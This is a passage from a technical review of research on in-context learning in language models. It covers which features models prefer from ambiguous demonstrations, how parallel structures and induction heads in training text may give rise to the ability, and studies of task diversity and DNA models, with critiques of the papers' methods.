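On this account, every word of the prompt, including the labels, is evidence about $T$. The labels "movie" and "other" strongly suggest a task about subject matter, while "1" and "0" fit any task with two classes. A rule about exclamation marks may have such a low prior probability that eight demonstrations are not enough to make it likely.

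Some results fit this well. In the entailment task, label words raised text-davinci-002's accuracy at telling government documents from fiction from 28.7% to 95.5%, while disambiguating examples raised it only to 66.0%. For another rival feature, whether a question began with a form of "be" or of "do", label words raised accuracy from 20.3% to 99.9%, and disambiguating examples raised it to 31.1%.

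A simpler explanation for these two cases is that the model could have picked the label most like the input without identifying any task, since "be" and "do" closely resemble the "is" and "does" in the questions. Label words had much smaller effects when they were "yes" and "no" after a short question. With the question "Uppercase words?", they raised accuracy on capital letters in reviews from 1.6% to 12.8%. With "Overlap?", they lowered accuracy on overlap between sentences by 3.2 points, while disambiguating examples raised it by 12.7 points.

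Later work suggests that models do both task recognition and task learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that removing one group of attention heads (the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens) made task recognition collapse, while removing another mainly made the answers less accurate.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on demonstrations whose labels were systematically flipped, such as favourable reviews marked "NEG". A model that only recognized the task would be unaffected by the flip, while one that learned only from the pairs would get nearly every answer wrong. An 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model fell between the two, with an accuracy on SST-2 of 92.5% after eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% after eight flipped ones.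 One flipped demonstration lowered accuracy by only 5 to 10 points on sentiment tasks, so the effect grew with more demonstrations. However, the prompts still asked for the sentiment, which contradicted the flipped demonstrations. Krishna Kumar's headline finding, a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, is uninformative because the rate counts answers that match both the true label and its opposite, which no answer can do.

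Disambiguating evidence seems to work better in some newer models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares demonstrations that fit several rules with ones that fit only one, using models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Demonstrations that fit only one rule gave higher accuracy on both tasks, and the gap generally grew as demonstrations increased from two to eight.

### Preference or inability

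A low feature accuracy may mean that the model can't compute the feature at all and has to use another one. This may partly explain davinci's results on paired texts. Even when eight demonstrations ruled out the rival feature, davinci's accuracy reached only 53.2% on entailment and 54.1% on question answering, barely better than chance. Toxicity may be a similar case, since no method brought text-davinci-002 above 61% on average.

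Text-davinci-002 followed the length of a review on 1.4% of items at first, but on 72.3% once the label words were "short" and "long". The model could evidently estimate length fairly well and had been using sentiment instead. The punctuation result remains unclear because no method got the model above 50%. Si and colleagues suspect that lexical overlap is hard for models to recognize. They don't report a test in which only one feature predicts the labels, which would be a useful control because a model that fails it can't use the feature.

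Some of the prompts in their appendix also have flaws that could lower the scores:

- The length instruction asks whether a text is longer than 40 words, then assigns "1" to shorter texts. With it, text-davinci-002 reached 18.9% on reviews but 80.4% on comments, so the wording was confusing at worst.
- For capital letters in comments, the explanations for "1" and "0" are identical, and both state that the comment contains a fully capitalized word. If the experiment used this text, it would account for a score of 52.0% where explanations averaged 86.5% across the toxicity task.
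- The instruction about negation words assigns "1" to sentences without them, whereas the label words and explanations assign it to sentences with them. Unless the labelling changed between runs, some of these prompts contradicted their own demonstrations.

Si and colleagues acknowledge that their study is limited to GPT-3, four two-class tasks and hand-picked features. They also warn against reading the toxicity results as evidence that models have no bias about gender, race or religion. They leave open how pre-training produces the biases they found.

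### Feature preferences in later models

In *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) ran a very similar test on versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o, which accept images as well as text. In one task, a green cube was a "dax" and a yellow sphere was a "fep", and the model had to name a yellow cube. The models mostly generalised by shape, as people do, and in the naming tasks this preference was stronger with photographs than with descriptions. In descriptions, the feature named first had more influence, so "an object that has color red and shape cube" made models more likely to generalise by colour. Allen and colleagues suggest that models may treat the first-named feature as the important one because people often write that way. The size of these effects, and sometimes their direction, varied between models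 and tasks.

Length still matters in some settings. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, used the longest examples of one class and the shortest of the other as demonstrations, so that either the task or length could explain the labels. Five open models, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, did worse on test items whose length went against the pattern. The effect generally appeared at around eight demonstrations and typically grew with more. On one dataset, an average difference of about three tokens between the classes was enough to produce it. Model size had no consistent effect, although the largest model in that comparison had only 6.7 billion parameters. The main results come from entailment and paraphrase datasets designed to be hard, so the models may have used length because the intended feature was difficult, much as davinci seems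 to have done.

Numerical tasks raise the same problem, because many curves pass through the same few points. Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion weights up to 49 pairs of inputs and outputs and asked for the next output. To find out what kind of curve the models expected, they calculated how probable each prediction was under rough and smooth Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over curves. With one input variable, the roughest process fitted best. But this measure is biased towards roughness, because a rough process spreads its probability widely and so gives almost any prediction a reasonable score. Even predictions made by a smooth process looked rough, and after a correction the models sometimes appeared to favour smoother curves. With three or four input variables,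 the smoothest process fitted best even without the correction. Further training on smooth curves made the smallest model's predictions smoother.

Newer models also use shortcuts even without ambiguous demonstrations. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) wrote 6,000 entailment problems for *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*. Each problem has five features that tend to push models towards answering "entailment", including high lexical overlap and a short second sentence. The correct answers were evenly split between entailment, contradiction and neutral, so guessing would score 33%. In a later revision of the paper, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 53.2% and 61.1%. Qwen3 scored 86.3% on ordinary entailment problems.

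The answer key is debatable for the neutral items, which describe a person with a unisex name and then refer to "he". Sun and colleagues count the relation as neutral because the first sentence does not give the person's gender, but many readers would assume that "he" is the same person and answer "entailment". A model that always did so and made no other mistakes would still score 66.7%, and all four models scored lower. Letting the models reason before answering added at most 2.3 points. When each problem contained only three of the features, reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score from 70.7% to 87.9%.

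## What in the training text gives rise to in-context learning

Si and colleagues tested which features models prefer. Chen and colleagues asked the more basic question of how pre-training on ordinary text produces in-context learning. They attribute it to parallel structures, which are pairs of phrases that follow a similar template.

### Finding parallel structures

Their main example comes from a passage about infant deaths. One sentence contains the phrase "mortality rates again in 2015", and a later one begins "Infant mortality in 2013". Both phrases mention mortality and end with a year. The first can help a model predict how the second will end, much as a demonstration can help it predict the next label.

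Formally, a phrase is a pair $(c, x)$, where $x$ is its last token and $c$ is the text before it. Two phrases form a parallel structure if they occur in the same context window and come from the same distribution over such pairs. The definition is loose enough that "We will estimate" and "it can be" qualify, because both consist of a pronoun, a modal verb and a main verb.

No ordinary statistical test can tell whether two single phrases come from the same distribution. Chen and colleagues therefore relied on a consequence: if both phrases are examples of one task, practice on the first should help with the second. They start from a trained model with weights $w$ and take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on the earlier ("former") phrase:

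$$w_f = w + \eta\, \nabla_w \log p(x_f \mid c_f; w).$$

They then measure how much this step improves the prediction of the last token of the later ("latter") phrase:

$$\alpha = \log \frac{p(x_l \mid c_l; w_f)}{p(x_l \mid c_l; w)}.$$

If the step on "2015" raised the probability of "2013" from 2% to 3%, $\alpha$ would be $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$. A larger $\alpha$ means a stronger parallel structure. The context $c_l$ contains at most about a dozen tokens, so when the phrases are far apart, the first can help predict the second only through the changed weights.

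Doing this separately for every phrase in a window of 1,024 tokens would take about a thousand gradient steps. The researchers instead took one step on each group of 128 neighbouring phrases, reducing the number to about eight. On 10,000 sampled windows, the approximate scores correlated with the exact ones at 0.71. The shortcut identifies the stretch of text containing the earlier phrase that helped, but not the phrase itself.

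This makes the working definition broader than the verbal one. A gradient step on 128 tokens of a basketball report may teach the model a template or just make basketball words more probable. The detected pairs included exact repetitions, synonyms, line breaks followed by a year, and basketball players followed by their positions. The two phrases in a pair were 343 tokens apart on average (median 292). Chen and colleagues suggest that training on pairs this far apart may explain why models can still use the earliest demonstrations in a long prompt.

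### Corrupting them

To test whether in-context learning depends on these pairs, the researchers took the highest-scoring ones and replaced the last token of the second phrase in each with a random token. "Infant mortality in 2013" might become "Infant mortality in purple". They then continued training four GPT-2 models, with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters, on the corrupted text, using four levels of corruption from 5% to 20%. The text came from OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's original training data.

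Other runs used clean text, or text with the same number of random tokens at random positions. Two further ablations tested other explanations. One left exact repetitions intact by not corrupting pairs that end in the same two tokens. The other corrupted long-range dependencies that are not parallel structures, by replacing tokens that are easier to predict from the whole preceding window than from a few words. Long-range dependencies in general were a plausible source of in-context learning because Shi and others had reported in 2023 that placing related texts together in pre-training improves it.

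The nine test tasks were simple. Four involved words: changing a verb's form, turning adjectives into nouns and back, changing upper or lower case, and telling synonyms from antonyms. The other five used arbitrary sequences, which the model had to copy, search, complete, check for palindromes or reduce to their last token. Each prompt contained 64, 96 or 128 demonstrations. The table shows the average accuracy Chen and colleagues report, in percentage points above random guessing.

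| Weights in the model | Clean text | Random tokens corrupted | Parallel structures corrupted | Same, repetitions spared | Other long-range dependencies corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 22.4 | 17.3 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| 345 million | 34.8 | 34.9 | 16.7 | 20.8 | 28.1 |
| 744 million | 38.6 | 42.6 | 24.3 | 28.6 | 37.6 |
| 1.6 billion | 38.7 | 41.2 | 24.0 | 31.8 | 37.6 |
| Average relative drop | – | 1.5% | 51.1% | 37.9% | 17.5% |

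Corrupting parallel structures lowered scores the most at every model size, but the effect generally shrank as models grew, which the averages don't show. Relative to clean text, the drop was 77% in the smallest model, 52% in the next, and 37% and 38% in the two largest. The 1.5% for random tokens is an average of opposite effects. Random noise lowered the smallest model's score by 23%, made no difference to the next, and raised the scores of the two largest by 10% and 6%. The paper states that both kinds of noise hurt performance, but random noise did so only in the smallest model.

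Because noise itself has effects, the random-token runs are arguably the better baseline. Compared with those runs, corrupting parallel structures lowered the smallest model's score by 12 points and the other three models' scores by 17 or 18. By this measure, the effect shows no sign of fading with model size. But all four models come from one family and are small by present standards, so we can't tell from them what happens in much larger models.

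Sparing exact repetitions reduced the damage, but in the smaller models most of it remained. Accuracy on the copying task still fell by 81.8% on average, even though the repetitions were intact. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that models generalise from one kind of parallel structure to another. The effect varied by task, however. In the largest model, copying fell from 29.4 to 10.6 points, while verb inflection stayed at about 59.

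A low score could also mean that a model has forgotten how to inflect verbs rather than how to use demonstrations. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers fine-tuned the models on 128 examples of each task. Models trained on corrupted parallel structures then scored almost the same as those trained on random noise, with 49.9% against 50.4% at the smallest size and 62.4% against 62.1% at the largest. This suggests that corrupting the parallel structures had not made the tasks harder to learn through fine-tuning. But fine-tuning can also reteach a lost skill, so the result doesn't prove that the models had kept it.

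### Unlearning a pattern and never meeting it

All four models could already learn in context before the experiment. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the relevant tokens with random ones during further training, so that the models could unlearn this ability. Skipping those tokens would have left it in place.

The use of random tokens weakens the causal claim. When a model follows an earlier phrase and meets a random token instead, its loss is high, so training pushes it to rely less on earlier phrases. This could damage in-context learning even if the ability had originally come from something else. Random noise is an imperfect control because it also replaces tokens that no earlier phrase helps to predict. The long-range ablation is a better control because it also penalises the use of distant text, and it did much less harm to in-context learning. The experiment gives good evidence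 that GPT-2's in-context learning relies on the same mechanism as its prediction of parallel phrases. Testing whether parallel structures created that mechanism would require training from scratch, which the researchers considered too expensive.

### Induction heads and training without copying

A later study did train models from scratch, but without rewarding exact repetition. Exact repetition matters because of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Suppose "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text, and "Ada" appears again later. An attention head in an earlier layer has recorded at the position of "Lovelace" that the previous token was "Ada". The induction head uses this record to find "Lovelace" and raise its probability as the next token.

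In 2022, Catherine Olsson and others observed that induction heads form suddenly during training, at about the time models become much better at using context. They hypothesised that these heads underlie a wide range of in-context learning. Chen and colleagues conjectured that models may also use them for parallel structures, but did not test this.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the hypothesis with a training method called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The figures here come from a 2026 revision. The method leaves the text unchanged but ignores the loss on any token that an induction head could copy. For a sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots$, the ignored positions are

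$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}.$$

In the example, the second "Ada" still counts towards the loss, but the second "Lovelace" does not. The researchers trained two models with 1 billion weights on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one in the ordinary way and one with HAPAX, which excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss.

The method suppressed copying. The HAPAX model's accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and only one of its 128 attention heads ever became a strong pattern-matcher, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Ignoring the same number of tokens at random did not suppress copying. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model repeated sequences with 93.7% accuracy, the randomly masked model with 93.5% and the HAPAX model with 13.3%.

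HAPAX was much less accurate than the ordinary model on tasks that require picking a word out of the input. On choosing the first of three words, it scored 19.1%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary model. The main test used 34 tasks whose answers do not appear in the input, such as giving a country's capital, with five demonstrations in each prompt. Since a demonstration can have the same answer as the test item, the researchers also ran a version that kept the correct answer out of the demonstrations. The table gives accuracy in percent.

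| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Rules about letters (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation of words (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Sentence-level classification (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

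The two models scored nearly the same with ordinary prompts. Şahin and colleagues conclude from the other comparison, which HAPAX led by 7 points, that part of the ordinary model's score came from copying answers out of the demonstrations. They are right, but the lead overstates HAPAX's advantage. Under HAPAX, the right answer never repeats an earlier pair at a position that counts in training, so the model learns to avoid repetition. Six of its ten strongest pattern-matching heads lowered the probability of the repeated token, compared with two in the ordinary model. Avoiding repetition helps whenever the correct answer is guaranteed not to be in the demonstrations. Sentiment classification has two labels, so all five demonstrations then carry the wrong one, and a model can succeed by rejecting it. A HAPAX model with 2.8 billion weights scored 86.7% on this version and 28.8% with ordinary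 prompts.

The word tasks are better evidence, because their answers are rarely shared and keeping them out changes almost nothing. HAPAX scored 78.2% on past tenses, against 55.3% for the ordinary model, and 76.6% on plurals, against 63.9%. Both models also did better on most tasks with five demonstrations than with one, so they were using the prompt. When the answer was kept out, both began to improve at about the same point in training, although induction heads never formed suddenly in the HAPAX model.

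Researchers had often tracked in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure jumps when induction heads form in ordinary training, but it worsened over HAPAX training even as the model learned the tasks. The measure mostly reflects copying, so the timing of the jump, which Olsson and others observed, is weaker evidence about other kinds of in-context learning.

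The result indirectly supports the account of He He's group. Like the 37.9% drop, it suggests that in-context learning needs more than exact repetition. But HAPAX keeps the looser parallel structures. In the mortality passage, "2013" would still count towards the loss unless "in 2013" had appeared earlier. The study therefore shows that a model can learn in context without practice in exact copying, but leaves open whether it can do so without parallel structures.

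A stricter version of HAPAX comes closer to testing that. It also ignores a token if the model's internal representations of that token and the one before it are very similar to those of an earlier pair. This could well cover "in 2013" after "in 2015". Average accuracy fell to 10.9% with ordinary prompts and 12.8% with the answer kept out, below the ordinary model in both cases. Chen and colleagues' account would predict such a fall, but the stricter version ignored 52.5% of all tokens, and losing so much training signal might also explain it. Accuracy on translation, however, rose to 7.9%.

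### Other properties of the training data

Some in-context learning may need very little structure. Wibisono and Wang (2024), in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, show mathematically that a model can complete certain word pairs, such as a country and its capital, just by learning which words occur together, without attention or information about word order. Rules that must apply to unfamiliar tokens, such as giving a word's first letter, do require information about position. They also found that in-context learning can fail, for example when word pairs appeared only in fixed positions during training. In-context learning may therefore have different origins for different tasks, which would help explain why HAPAX harmed performance on some tasks but not others.

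Chen and colleagues also attribute in-context learning partly to the diversity of parallel structures, since each type resembles a different task. They didn't vary diversity while holding the number of structures constant, so their evidence for this is mainly the variety they found and the ablation that left repetitions in place. Studies with artificial data can control diversity directly, and their results are mixed.

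Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from its prompt. Each task is a vector $\mathbf{w}$ that relates inputs to outputs by $y = \langle \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{w}\rangle + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is noise. Matrices $C_{\text{train}}$ and $C_{\text{test}}$ describe how the tasks vary in training and in testing. The exact formula for the error is complicated, but the paper offers a simpler measure of mismatch as a guide:

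$$\frac{1}{d}\,\mathrm{tr}\!\left(C_{\text{test}}\, C_{\text{train}}^{-1}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Suppose training tasks vary in two directions, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4. Test tasks that vary only in the first direction, with variance 2, give a mismatch of 0.625. Test tasks that vary only in the second give 2.5. When training and test tasks are well matched, seeing more distinct tasks in training steadily lowers the error. When they are badly matched, it can raise it. The full alignment measure, which comes from the exact formula, also predicted how well nonlinear transformers did at regression.

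Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, examined how often unusual tasks should appear. A heavy-tailed distribution contains extreme tasks more often than a bell curve does. Their theory predicts that heavy tails help a model identify the right task from its prompt, especially when test tasks differ from training tasks, but worsen generalization when training data is limited. Experiments on predicting random processes supported this. Neither study used natural text, so they don't show how much variety web text has or needs, but they suggest that adding more kinds of parallel structure would not always help.

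In-context learning can also arise from training on sequences other than human language. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next letter of DNA. They wrote 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit. For each prompt, they picked two DNA letters at random to stand for 0 and 1. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of demonstrations, and the versions with 7 billion and 40 billion weights exceeded 40% with 128 demonstrations. A baseline that always gave the most common output in the prompt did not improve with more demonstrations.

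Qwen3 language models showed a similar trend on the same rules written in random digits, and the 14-billion-parameter version reached nearly 35%. This doesn't show that DNA models learn better, because the format suited Evo2, whose training data consists of long strings of a few symbols, and Qwen3's scores rose sharply when the prompts used actual 0s and 1s.

Breslow and colleagues present the result as a challenge to explanations based only on properties of language, among which they list parallel structures. They accept, however, that language and DNA may share the properties that matter. Parallel structures could be one of these shared properties, because Chen and colleagues' definition requires only two sequences of tokens from the same distribution, and genomes contain many repeats and recurring motifs. Chen and colleagues' detection method needs only a model that predicts the next token,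 so researchers could run it on Evo2 to check whether DNA contains parallel structures.
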